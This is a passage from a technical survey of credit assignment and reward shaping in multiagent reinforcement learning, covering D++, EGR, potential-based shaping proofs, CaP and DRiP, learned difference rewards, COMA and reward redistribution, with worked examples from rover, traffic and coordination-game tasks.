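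A *Gaussian process* gives a best estimate of the reward in any situation, along with a standard deviation. In situations similar to those the agents have already experienced, the estimate is close to the rewards they received and the standard deviation is small. In unfamiliar situations, the estimate falls back to a default, here zero, and the standard deviation is large. Each rover keeps its own model and updates it whenever it receives the team's true score.

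EGR puts these two numbers into D++. Write Ĝ for the model's estimate of G and σ for its standard deviation, both for the team with n hypothetical partners added:

EGR's D++(n) = [Ĝ + ασ − G(z)] / n

The constant α sets how optimistic the reward is. To keep the rewards stable, Dixit and colleagues restricted σ to between 0.4 and 1.2.

Suppose α = 5 and a lone rover is beside a target that no team has tried. With two hypothetical partners, Ĝ is 0 and σ is 1.2, so the reward is (0 + 6 − 0)/2 = 3, all of it from uncertainty. If three rovers later observe the target and find it is worth 9, σ falls to 0.4 and a lone rover's reward rises to (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5. If they find it is worthless, the reward falls to (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

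That last figure would never reach zero, because σ cannot go below 0.4 in the formula. EGR therefore adds an uncertainty check before each D++ calculation. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the agent receives an estimate of D instead. As published, the program tests one hypothetical partner before two, so if pairs of rovers have often visited a target, the search may end before it reaches the untried group of three.

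### A uniform map and two rings

Dixit and colleagues first tested EGR on a 30 × 30 map with randomly placed rovers and targets and a coupling of 3. They compared it with a neural network's estimate of G and with D++ calculated from the true formula, which they call an unrealistic upper bound. The network did badly because its stepping-stone rewards were roughly the same everywhere on the map. EGR performed much better than the network and fairly close to the upper bound.

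The size of the team is unclear because the paper's text gives 10 rovers and 18 targets, but the results caption gives 18 rovers and 10 targets. The two versions differ in difficulty, since ten rovers can form three groups of three while eighteen can form six. The ranking of the three rewards holds either way if all three were tested on the same version.

The second map had an inner ring of targets worth 5 each and an outer ring worth 15 each, all with a coupling of 3. The rovers started at the centre and had time to observe only about 40 percent of the targets. Rovers trained on D++ learned to observe the inner ring and stayed there. Those trained on EGR also began with the inner ring, but with enough training they left it and formed teams in the outer ring. They took longer to converge but finished with a higher score than the D++ rovers, even though D++ used the true formula for G.

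Dixit and colleagues argue that D++ training discourages a rover from leaving a working team because leaving lowers the system reward. A simple calculation suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Ignoring distance again, a rover in an inner-ring team earns D = 5, whereas a lone rover at an outer target would earn D++(2) = 15/2 = 7.5, so the rover should gain by leaving. But it earns the 7.5 only once it is within range of an outer target, and it earns nothing in the gap between the rings. A rover that wanders halfway across and turns back therefore loses reward. EGR attaches a reward to unexplored places, which makes a rover more likely to complete the crossing.

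Dixit and colleagues then put the more valuable targets in the inner ring. EGR rovers still went to the outer ring, observed the rewards there, and came back.

A third experiment raised the coupling from 2 to 9. At 2, all the methods performed about equally well, since rovers meet by chance often enough. Above 2, the neural network failed to learn, while EGR declined only slightly and stayed close to D++ with the true formula. The experiment used fewer targets at higher couplings so that the rovers would have enough time, which means the scores at different couplings come from somewhat different tasks.

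### When the partners never come

A stepping-stone reward credits an agent for a success that has not happened, so it can be misaligned with G. D is aligned with G only because the agent cannot influence the subtracted term, as Gonzalez, Iyer and Tumer (2025) also point out in *Influence Based Reward Shaping Without A Heuristic*. In D++ the subtracted term is G itself, which the agent can influence, so an action that raises G raises D++ only if it would raise the hypothetical team's score by even more.

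The two rings show one kind of disagreement. If a rover leaves an inner-ring team of three for an outer target, G drops from 5 to 0, while the rover's own reward goes up from 5 to 7.5. In general, with a coupling of m, a rover gains by breaking up a working team if

value of the new target / (m − 1) > value of the old target

The disagreement is useful here. Each of the two rovers left behind earns 5, because it needs one hypothetical partner. If one of them joins the rover at the outer target, both earn 15 there. The last rover, now alone and earning 2.5, also earns 15 if it follows, and G is then 15 instead of 5. A reward perfectly aligned with G could not have prompted the first move, because that move makes the team worse off. With a coupling of 9, however, the new target would have to be worth more than eight times the old one for the first rover to gain by leaving.

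Other disagreements do not lead the team to a higher G. Suppose four rovers have found two targets, each worth 9 with a coupling of 3, and two rovers are standing at each. G is zero, but each rover earns D++(1) = 9 because it needs just one more partner. If one rover crossed to the other target, G would rise to 9, but the rover would still earn 9, now from D. It would lose reward overall if the journey took several steps without reward. The rovers are therefore at a Nash equilibrium of the shaped reward, even though G is zero. Under D alone, crossing would raise the rover's reward from 0 to 9.

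The same happens if the team is too small. Two rovers at a target that needs three each earn 9 indefinitely, even though no third rover exists. A designer can prevent this by limiting the number of hypothetical partners to the number of real teammates who could reach the target in time. That limit would not help the two pairs, because the partner each pair needs exists and is at the other target.

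Comparing D++ with D gives only partial protection. It stops the reward from collapsing when the team succeeds, and it gives a team that has completed a target a reward based on its real contribution. But the procedure takes the higher of the two rewards, so when D is zero, as it is in both of the stuck cases, the agents still receive any positive D++.

EGR's shrinking uncertainty goes further, because the optimistic reward for a place fades once the team has tried it. The reversed rings are good evidence of this. But the uncertainty shrinks only for situations that occur. If three rovers never meet at a target, the model has no direct data on that outcome, and rovers that wait may keep receiving an optimistic reward.

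These stuck cases are calculated examples. In experiments by Rahmattalabi and colleagues, training on D++ produced a much higher G than training on the other two rewards. Random exploration, unequal targets and changes in starting position would help break up two stuck pairs. Still, a designer who sees high stepping-stone rewards and a G of zero late in training should suspect that the rovers are waiting for each other.

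### Getting a first success in other ways

Rockefeller and colleagues made the task easier at first, so that real partners turned up by chance. In their map with 30 rovers, each target needed one rover for the first 250 generations, two for the next 250, then three, four and five for 500 generations each, and finally six. Teams trained on D with this schedule scored 14.0, and those trained on G scored 9. A schedule that enlarged the map instead of raising the number of rovers required produced almost the same scores. Throughout, the rovers earned rewards for targets they had actually observed, although under easier rules. This method requires the designer to change the rules of the task, which is simple in a simulator but often impossible outside one.

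Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination*, object to D++-style shaping because it requires extensive knowledge of the task and may change the problem being solved. Their method, MERL, optimizes the local and team rewards separately. One learning process trains rovers purely on a local reward, which is higher the closer a rover is to its nearest target. A second process evolves a population of whole teams and judges them purely by the team reward G. MERL periodically copies the locally trained rovers into the population as another team. Evolution then spreads any useful behavior they have learned, or eliminates them for their low G if they have only learned to sit beside targets.

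For comparison, Khadka and colleagues trained rovers on a weighted sum of the two rewards with MADDPG, a widely used multiagent algorithm. With a coupling of 3, these rovers learned to navigate to targets, but some pursued them alone, others moved at random, and the team observed none of the four targets. MERL's rovers formed two groups of three and observed three of the four. They also learned with a coupling of 7, whereas the other methods' performance deteriorated quickly beyond 3. Khadka and colleagues also tried a range of weights for the sum in a related algorithm, but the rovers made no progress with any of them.

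Gonzalez and colleagues examined a different reason for D to be zero. A drone can see a target but cannot capture it, and a rover can capture the target but cannot see it. Only the rover's distance from the target counts toward G, so deleting the drone from the record of a run leaves G unchanged. An *indirect difference reward* works much like fixing the drone's effect set. It deletes the drone together with the teammates it influenced, so the drone gets credit for guiding the rover, but the designer has to know who influenced whom. In 50 runs with an already trained pair, the drone always led the rover to the target, and when the researchers froze the drone, the rover stayed near its starting point. They propose using such comparisons to measure influence, but had not yet trained a team with a reward based on them. One difficulty is that the drone's own actions partly determine which teammates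 are deleted, so the subtracted term depends on those actions.

The most recent method from this group, presented in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026), rewards exploration without estimating G. It compares how common an agent's current and previous observations have been in that agent's past, and it takes the rest of the team into account when deciding which past observations are similar enough to count. In the rover task, it multiplies the resulting bonus by a target's value when the rover comes within range and adds the result to the team reward.

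The paper describes the raw score as higher when an agent's observation fits what its teammates are doing. The algorithm reverses the sign and converts the result to a positive number, so the agent's bonus is largest when its new observation is rarer than the last. This conversion turns a raw score of zero into a bonus of log 2, about 0.69. A rover parked beside a target, with nothing changing around it, would therefore receive 0.69 times the target's value at every step, whether or not it has partners.

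The teams still learned. The hardest tests had one distant target and exactly as many rovers as it needed, from three to six. Rovers rewarded only for the novelty of their own observations never observed the target, while those trained with the new reward learned to do so. A bonus for waiting does little harm there, because the task requires rovers to wait at the only target. The new reward also performed better with two targets and up to ten rovers. Aydeniz and colleagues did not compare it with D++ or EGR, and they expect it to become less effective in larger teams, where it is harder to estimate how common a situation is.

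## Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Two rovers beside a target that needs three can keep earning a stepping-stone reward forever, because it depends on where they are. Potential-based shaping instead rewards changes in the situation. An agent earns a bonus for moving to a better state and loses it when it goes back, so it gains nothing by waiting or going in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such a bonus never changes which policy is best for a single agent.

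### Earning a bonus and paying it back

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent goes from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, describes an agent in a row of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move along the row earns −1, and the final move into the goal earns 100. There is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step to the right along the row. A step right now earns 2 and a step left still earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. An agent that goes back and forth forever collects more reward than it could get from the goal. The best-known case of this mistake is a simulated cyclist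 that rode in circles.

If the designer now gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step right still earns 2, but a step left earns −4. A step right and back therefore earns a total of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

The general proof adds up the bonuses over a whole episode. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the discounted bonuses are

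[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the last state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence the state it starts in, so every possible return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. A nearly optimal policy also stays as close to optimal as it was before.

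With discounting, the bonuses around a loop do not add up to exactly zero. Suppose Φ(s) = −10 and γ = 0.9, and the agent leaves s and comes back two steps later. The bonuses around the loop add up to 0.81 × (−10) + 10 = 1.9. Without the loop, the bonuses from s to the end of the episode add up to 10. The loop delays those bonuses by two steps, which reduces them to 8.1, so the total is still 10.

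A plain bonus rewards an agent for approaching the goal but does not penalize it for moving away, so the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly by looping. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) calculated that in their 9 × 9 grid, reaching the goal is worth less than 1, while stepping back and forth between two squares forever is worth about 2. They trained 20 agents with a plain bonus, and none learned the task.

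Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus changes the best policy in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works cannot rely on such a bonus to leave the best policy unchanged.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The formula for F must use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 and stays there forever. With the correct formula, it gets 9 for the move and −1 for every later step, for a discounted total of zero. If the designer leaves γ out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent gets 10 for the move and nothing afterwards, so its total is 10 instead of zero.

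The potential must also be zero wherever an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which nonzero final potentials change which ending an agent prefers. From a state with potential 0, the agent can end the episode with a reward of 0 in a state with potential 1,000, or with a reward of 100 in a state with potential 10. The shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first ending for any discount factor γ above about 0.1. If both final potentials are set to zero, the shaped rewards are 0 and 100, and the agent prefers the second ending.

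Devlin and colleagues meet this condition by adding a step to the end of every episode. All agents move to the same final state whatever they do, and each receives 0 − Φ(s) for leaving its last real state. Grześ also applies the rule to episodes that a time limit cuts short. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not set the potential to zero at their time limit, but 324 steps of discounting had reduced any remainder to 4 percent of its size.

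Designers often want to change the potentials during training, for example because a program is learning them. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that this is safe if an agent's potential for a state is set when the agent enters and the same value is used when it leaves, because the terms in the sum still cancel. If the designer recalculated the potential on departure, an agent could enter a state valued at 5, leave after the value had dropped to 2, and keep the difference.

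They tested the result with potentials that kept changing. An agent in a maze received a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time it entered a square. It still learned the shortest route, which was 41 steps, as did an agent whose random potentials tended to be higher farther from the goal. Both took longer to learn it than an agent with no shaping.

Changing potentials are harder to handle in algorithms that store old experiences and learn from them again later. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a designer can recalculate both terms of a stored bonus with the current potential, so that the bonus has the same form at that moment as one from an ordinary fixed potential. The rewards still change during training, so the algorithm's learning target changes too.

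### A potential is a first guess

Write Q(s, a) for a Q-learning agent's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step the algorithm moves the estimate by a fraction of the error. With shaping, and with r as the ordinary reward, the error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. The same terms in a different order are

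r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This is the error of an agent that receives no shaping but starts with estimates higher by Φ. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) used this to prove that the two agents learn the same amount from the same experiences. They also act alike if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, because Φ(s) raises all those estimates equally. The result holds only for fixed potentials, because starting estimates cannot reflect later changes in Φ, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) show.

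The best potential for a state is therefore the highest return the agent can expect from there. A designer who knew that value for every state wouldn't need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can still help. In a grid that Klassen describes from the 1999 paper, each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80 percent of the time. Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps remaining by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

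In another grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential there was

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where t is the estimated number of steps for the whole trip and n is the number of flags collected. For a trip of 40 steps, the potential rises from −36 with no flags to −4 with all four. Collecting a flag thus brings an immediate reward, but the agent can't collect that reward repeatedly.

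Wiewiora notes that when the starting estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. That time grows only polynomially when the estimates are optimistic and the environment has no randomness.

### Several agents and one coordination game

When several agents learn together, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the question is whether shaping changes the Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping does not. With the other agents' policies fixed, a shaped agent's return for any sequence of events is its original return minus Φ(s₀). Because Φ(s₀) does not depend on the agent's policy, the agent gains or loses as much by switching policies as it would without shaping. This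 holds for every agent, however many receive shaping.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) reached the same result with a different proof that allows each agent its own potential. It also proved the converse for games, that any other bonus based on the change of state will alter the equilibria of some game.

The potential must depend on the state, not on the other agents' actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Giving each player the sum of both rewards changes the game by making mutual cooperation the only equilibrium, which may be what the designer wants.

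Potential-based shaping preserves all equilibria, including any bad ones. For example, the three traffic lights that settled on a 60-second cycle would still be at an equilibrium under any potential, but shaping can change how likely they are to end up there.

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which always earns 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents then choose between actions a and b, earning 10 if they match and losing 10 if they don't. There are three kinds of equilibrium play: taking the safe branch, matching on a, and matching on b. A mismatch is never an equilibrium, since the first agent could have taken the safe branch instead.

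While the agents are still choosing at random, the risky branch earns 10 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of zero. The safe branch looks much better, so some pairs settle on it before they learn to match.

Devlin and Kudenko compared four groups:

- One group received no shaping.
- A second had a good potential, with 5 for the start, 10 for the risky branch, 15 for a match and 0 elsewhere.
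- A third had a bad potential, which gave the 15 to a mismatch instead of a match.
- The fourth had a plain bonus, with nothing to repay, of 5 at the start, 10 on the risky branch and 30 for a mismatch.

Either potential lowers the return of each outcome by 5, because the start has a potential of 5. Under the plain bonus, a mismatch returns −10 + 10 + 30 = 30, not counting the 5 that every episode earns at the start.

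| Outcome | No shaping | Good potential | Bad potential | Plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents match | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Safe branch | 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Agents mismatch | −10 | −15 | −15 | 30 |

Each group played 100,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times. By the end, agents without shaping matched 72 percent of the time, and agents with the good potential matched 100 percent. After 2,000 episodes, the agents with the good potential were already more likely to match than the unshaped agents ever were.

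With the bad potential, matching fell to 0 percent. The agents settled on the safe branch within about 10,000 episodes, even though a mismatch had the highest potential. In effect, the potential gave them a mistaken first guess that mismatching was valuable. They probably tried it, lost 10 repeatedly, and gave up on the risky branch before learning to match.

Agents with the plain bonus converged on mismatching. The bonus of 30 for mismatching outweighed the penalty of 10, so they earned a high shaped reward while losing 10 of the real reward in every episode. In the table, mismatching is now the equilibrium, and matching and the safe branch are no longer equilibria.

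The zero-potential rule matters here too. Grześ points out that this game can gain a new equilibrium if episodes stop in states with non-zero potentials. For example, if a mismatch ends the episode with a potential of 30 and the other endings have a potential of zero, the leftover 30 acts as a bonus for mismatching. Mismatching is then worth 20 and matching 10, ignoring the constant from the starting state's potential.

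It is hard to predict which equilibrium a given potential will favour. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) used a version of the game with a safe reward of 5 and different learning settings. Their unshaped agents played the best policy less than 10 percent of the time. Agents with random potentials played it more often, and so did agents whose random potentials strongly favoured a mismatch. Neither shaped group ever settled on mismatching. The shaping carried no useful advice but changed how the agents explored.

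### Combining potentials with the difference reward

Devlin and colleagues designed two combinations of the difference reward D with potential-based shaping. *CaP*, short for "counterfactual as potential", uses the hypothetical team's score as the potential:

CaP = G + γG(s′₋ᵢ) − G(s₋ᵢ)

Here s₋ᵢ and s′₋ᵢ are the old and new states without agent i. The potential depends on what the teammates are doing at the time, so Devlin and colleagues treat it as dynamic, and the equilibria of G stay the same. The designer doesn't need to know anything about the task beyond what D requires.

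*DRiP*, short for "difference rewards incorporating potential-based reward shaping", adds an ordinary potential to D:

DRiP = D + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The designer supplies Φ. Here the guarantee protects the equilibria of D, which may not be those of G.

The two rovers at the narrow pass show why this matters, because D rewards rover A for blocking rover B's better photograph.

Under CaP without discounting, moving aside earns A 12 + 12 − 0 = 24 when B takes the photograph. The second 12 is what the team would have scored without A. The extra step at the end of the episode subtracts it, leaving A with 12. Blocking earns A 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the extra step subtracts nothing.

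| What A receives in total | A moves aside | A stays in the pass |
|---|---|---|
| G | 12 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 10 |
| CaP | 12 | 10 |
| DRiP, leaving out the starting potential | 0 | 10 |

CaP's corresponding weakness is that it doesn't subtract the teammates' contributions from the total as D does, because over a whole episode it differs from G only by the starting potential. Devlin and colleagues recommend CaP where the guarantee is essential and DRiP otherwise, because DRiP performed significantly better.

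In the beach problem with one decision per episode, agents trained on DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than those trained on D alone. That speed-up depends on an unusually informative potential function. It assigned every agent to a section in the best possible arrangement and gave the agent a potential of 10 for being there, so it supplied a nearly complete solution.

Devlin and colleagues also tested worse heuristics. One, "Overcrowd All", gave a potential of 10 to any section with 8 to 13 agents, just above its capacity. Adding it to either G or D lowered the final score. The guarantee did not prevent this, because the heuristic led the agents to explore the wrong arrangements. The damage was less severe with D, and DRiP with this heuristic finished about as well as G with its best heuristic.

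A heuristic can also become less useful when the task changes. When the agents made five decisions per episode instead of one, the informative potential helped G much less, and CaP overtook G with that potential.

The grid with four points of interest was a better test of vague advice. The potential there was an agent's distance from the centre, so it encouraged the agents to spread out but contained no information about where the points were or what they were worth. On the 100 × 100 grid, DRiP scored up to 196 percent higher than D alone. Adding CaP's potential to DRiP did not help, and this combination typically did worse than D alone, because both parts carry the same information and together add noise.

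### Turning any bonus into a potential

Designers often find it easier to reward an action than to assign a number to every state. But giving an action a high potential can discourage it. Suppose a designer wants to encourage action a in state s, and so gives that pair a potential of 1 and every other pair 0. An agent that takes the action moves from a potential of 1 to 0, so it receives a shaping reward of −1.

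Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way round this. The designer writes any bonus B(s, a), and a second learning process works out a potential from it while the agent trains. This process estimates the total future bonus with its sign reversed, so once it has learned correctly,

Φ(s, a) = −B(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

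on average, where a′ is the agent's next action. Moving the terms around gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = B(s, a)

The left side has the form of a potential-based reward, and the right side is the designer's original bonus. The paper claimed that this would leave the best policy unchanged if all the potentials started at zero.

The first tests used a 20 × 20 grid with the goal at the bottom right, and the designer rewarded moves to the right or down. Agents given this bonus directly got worse over 100 episodes as they discovered a loop that kept earning it. Agents given the converted version learned much faster than agents without any bonus.

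In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found a mistake in the 2015 proof. An ordinary potential lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so it doesn't change how the actions rank. The converted bonus lowers each action's value by its own Φ(s, a), which can change the ranking. The 2015 proof corrected for this with the initial potentials, which were zero, but that is right only for the agent's first action. After that, the correction has to use the current potentials, which are no longer zero.

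The equations above also suggest that the claim was wrong. If the converted bonus equals the original on average at every step, an agent trained on it has the same incentives as one trained on the original, including any incentive to loop.

Behboudian and colleagues tested misleading advice in a 2 × 2 grid, using a bonus for moving away from the goal. Agents with the converted bonus failed to learn the shortest route, even with more exploration. Agents with the correct adjustment learned it, but when the researchers switched to good advice, these agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice.

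The replacement that Behboudian and colleagues propose, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward alone and uses the advice only when choosing actions. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where Q comes from the real reward and −Φ is the estimated future bonus. The weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 during training, so by the end the advice has no direct effect. A single agent with enough training left can then recover from bad advice. For a team this is less reassuring, since agents may already have settled on a poor equilibrium by the time the advice disappears.

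Later work has treated the objection inconsistently. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that the conversion can change which policy is best, but *MARS-RA* (2026) still cites the 2015 method as a safe way to embed arbitrary rewards. *MARS-RA* turns scores for each agent's contribution into changing potentials. These depend on the state and the time, as in Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 proof, so the flaw doesn't directly affect them.

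### What the guarantee leaves open

The proofs are about which policies are best, but an agent with limited training may never learn one of them. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, because it can steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured such effects on a small map where a line of lava with one gap separates the agent from the goal. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path through the gap. The shortest-path potential sped up learning. The straight-line potential had no clear benefit, and agents using it died in the lava more than twice as often early in training.

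The zero-potential rule helps explain the deaths. The straight-line potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and the lava must also have a potential of 0 because it ends the episode. An agent halfway along therefore gets about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most 0.12 for a step toward the goal. The bonuses add up to the same total over the whole episode either way, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that has not yet found the goal has no reason to collect them slowly on the way there when it can collect them sooner by stepping into the lava.

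On another map with a wall instead of the lava, some agents trained on the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. A negative potential gives a small positive reward for standing still, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potentials to turn that reward into a penalty. This did not fix the problem, so the small reward cannot be the whole explanation.

A single agent that keeps exploring can eventually correct a bad start, but a team may not, because its members can get stuck at a poor equilibrium. In the coordination game, the agents with the bad potential settled on the safe branch and stayed there for 90,000 more episodes.

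A potential also cannot repair the reward it is added to. If traffic light B trains on its local reward, its long green still earns it more of that reward under any potential, at the expense of the street as a whole. Using G instead fixes this problem, but G may also be wrong. If the designer counts only cars on the main street, the best policy under G may be to keep the side streets on red all day, and potential-based shaping will preserve that policy too.

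## Learning the shaped reward when it cannot be calculated

Designers often have only the score itself, such as a total flow that a central office broadcasts to the three traffic lights after each trial, with no formula for G and no simulator. They can train a program on past scores to estimate the hypothetical score in a difference reward, but the agents then learn from a reward that includes the program's errors.

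### One estimate per agent

Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, gave each agent its own running estimate of G. Each learning step works like this:

1. Every agent acts and receives the broadcast score G.
2. Agent i updates Ĝᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ), its estimate of the score that usually follows when it observes sᵢ and takes action aᵢ.
3. The agent's reward is G minus its estimate for a fixed default observation and action.

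An agent needs no more information for this than it would need to learn from G.

In a bar problem with 1,000 agents and ten nights, teams trained on this estimate scored almost ten times as high as teams trained on G. They ended up nearly level with teams trained on the true difference reward, D, but took much longer to get there. The estimate was less accurate in a rover task in which a single rover can observe a target:

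| Rovers trained on the estimate | 10 rovers | 100 rovers |
|---|---|---|
| Score as a share of the score with true D | 88% | 79% |
| Improvement over G | 23% | 49% |

Colby and colleagues also ran their simulation-trained policies on five real robots, with ten people as targets. The robots observed nine of the people, and then all ten after the people had moved.

The method removes less noise than true D does. In the game where 100 agents each add +1 or −1 to G, with −1 as the default, an agent's true D is 2 if it chooses +1 and 0 if it chooses −1, whatever the others do. The agent's estimate for the default is the average of many past scores, about −1 while the others choose at random, so its estimated reward is G + 1. This is right on average, but it still varies randomly by about 10 because of the other 99 agents. True D removes that variation by subtracting what those agents did on this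 particular trial, which an agent cannot determine from its own observations alone. Colby and colleagues say that early in training the estimate is little more than a noisy version of G, and that it improves as the other agents settle down.

One possible reason it did so much better than G in the bar is that subtracting a typical score changes how agents explore. If an agent's estimates start at zero and G is always positive, the first night it tries looks better than the nine it hasn't tried. Subtracting the typical score removes that advantage.

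To measure alignment, Colby and colleagues moved one rover at random in a million random situations and checked whether G and its estimate Ĝ changed in the same direction. They did in 94 percent of cases with 10 rovers and 78 percent with 100. This tests the estimate rather than the reward. Subtracting the same number from every score would leave the reward perfectly aligned with G, but evolution chooses among 25 neural networks for each rover, and each network has its own Ĝ. A network whose estimate for the default is too low gets a higher reward regardless of how well the rover drives.

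### One estimate for the whole team

More noise disappears if the estimator can see what everyone did. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, trained a single neural network to predict the team's reward from the full state and all the agents' actions. This requires a central record during training, but not the formula for G, and the agents don't need the network once training ends. The method, Dr.ReinforceR, calculates an agent's reward in three steps:

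1. Hold the other agents' actions fixed and predict the team's reward for each action the agent could have taken.
2. Average these predictions, weighting each by the probability that the agent's current policy gives to that action.
3. Subtract the average from the reward the team really received.

The average replaces the default action, so the designer doesn't have to choose one. In the game with 100 agents, a well-trained network predicts the sum of the other 99 choices, plus 1 or minus 1 depending on the agent's own choice. If the agent chooses at random, the average is the sum of the other 99, and subtracting it from the prediction leaves the agent's own +1 or −1.

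Castellini and colleagues tested this on 10 × 10 grids. In one task, rovers spread out over landmarks, and in the other, predators keep a randomly moving prey in sight. A companion method, Dr.Reinforce, used the true reward formula and learned good policies at every team size. Dr.ReinforceR matched it with three rovers but fell behind in larger teams. In the predator task, it matched or came close to Dr.Reinforce at every team size. Dr.ReinforceR also did better than a local estimate like the one Colby and colleagues use.

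The paper includes a proof that, on average, these rewards push each agent's policy in the same direction as the team's reward would. This is true in a one-step game, but the proof leaves out the effect of an agent's action on later states. Suppose agent A can open a door in the first step, and agent B scores 10 in the second if the door is open. Opening the door earns nothing in the first step. Once it is open, the team gets 10 in the second step whatever A does then, so A's reward is 10 − 10 = 0. A's rewards are also zero if it leaves the door shut, so they give it no reason to open the door, even though doing so earns the team 10.

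The proof assumes that everything the method subtracts is independent of the agent's current action, but this is true only of the current step's term. The later terms depend on states that the action helped bring about, which is also why D rewarded a rover for blocking the narrow pass. Subtracting only the current step's prediction from the team's full return would make the proof valid but would leave in the noise from later steps.

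### A critic that looks ahead

COMA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, credits A for opening the door because it estimates more than the immediate reward. It trains a *critic*, a network that estimates Q(s, a), the team's expected return from state s onwards after the joint action a. As Castellini and colleagues describe it, agent i then learns from

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ over b of πᵢ(b | s) Q(s, (b, a₋ᵢ))

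where πᵢ(b | s) is the probability that agent i chooses action b, and a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. The sum is the *counterfactual baseline*, the return the team could expect if agent i drew its action afresh from its own policy while the others kept theirs. If A opens the door half the time, the critic's values are 10 for opening and 0 for leaving it shut, so the baseline is 5. A gets +5 for opening and −5 for not opening.

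The critic is difficult to train. A reward network is trained to predict rewards that have already been received, but a critic is usually trained to predict the next reward plus its own estimate for the next state, so errors in one estimate spread to others. The values the critic has to learn also change whenever any agent's policy changes.

In the 2020 tests, COMA learned good policies with three rovers but did worse than Dr.ReinforceR at every team size. With five or eight predators, it did worse even than agents that learned separately from the shared reward. Castellini and colleagues measured larger prediction errors for COMA's critic than for the reward network, especially in the rover task. The tests were small, though, and the researchers tuned the learning rates for teams of three and reused them for larger teams. In the rover task, the reward changes with every move, so ignoring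 delayed effects probably does little harm to performance. A task in which actions have delayed effects, such as opening doors, would be a fairer test of what a critic adds.

### Dividing up one final score

Sometimes the shared reward is broadcast only at the end of the episode. *Reward redistribution* trains a network to predict the final score from the episode's record, then uses it to spread that score over the steps. *RUDDER* (2018) introduced this for a single agent. It rewards the agent for changes in the predicted score, so a step that raises the prediction from 2 to 7 receives a reward of 5. If the step rewards always add up to the final score and there is no discounting, every episode keeps its original total, so the best policies stay the same.

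*Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) extends the idea to teams. Its network takes in every agent's observations and produces one reward per step, which all the agents share. This shared reward helps with temporal credit, but the learning algorithm still has to handle structural credit.

TAR², from Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR2*, divides the score in both directions. Agent i's share at step t is

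rᵢ,ₜ = (agent i's weight at step t) × (weight of step t) × final score

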